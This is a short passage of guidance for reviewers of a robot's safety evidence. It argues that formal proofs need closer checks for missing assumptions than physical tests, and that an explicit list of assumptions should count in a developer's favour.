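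Reviewers should ask the same questions about proofs and tests, but they have reason to examine proofs more closely for missing assumptions. A test on the real robot includes its brakes, wiring and processor even if nobody thought to mention them, while a proof includes only what someone wrote into the model. A proof is also more likely to lead to a claim containing the word "never".

A reviewer should count a clear list of assumptions in the developer's favour, even if the list is long, and ask the test team to write one too. Marking a proof down for its long list when a test report has none would be unfair, and would reward developers for leaving assumptions out.
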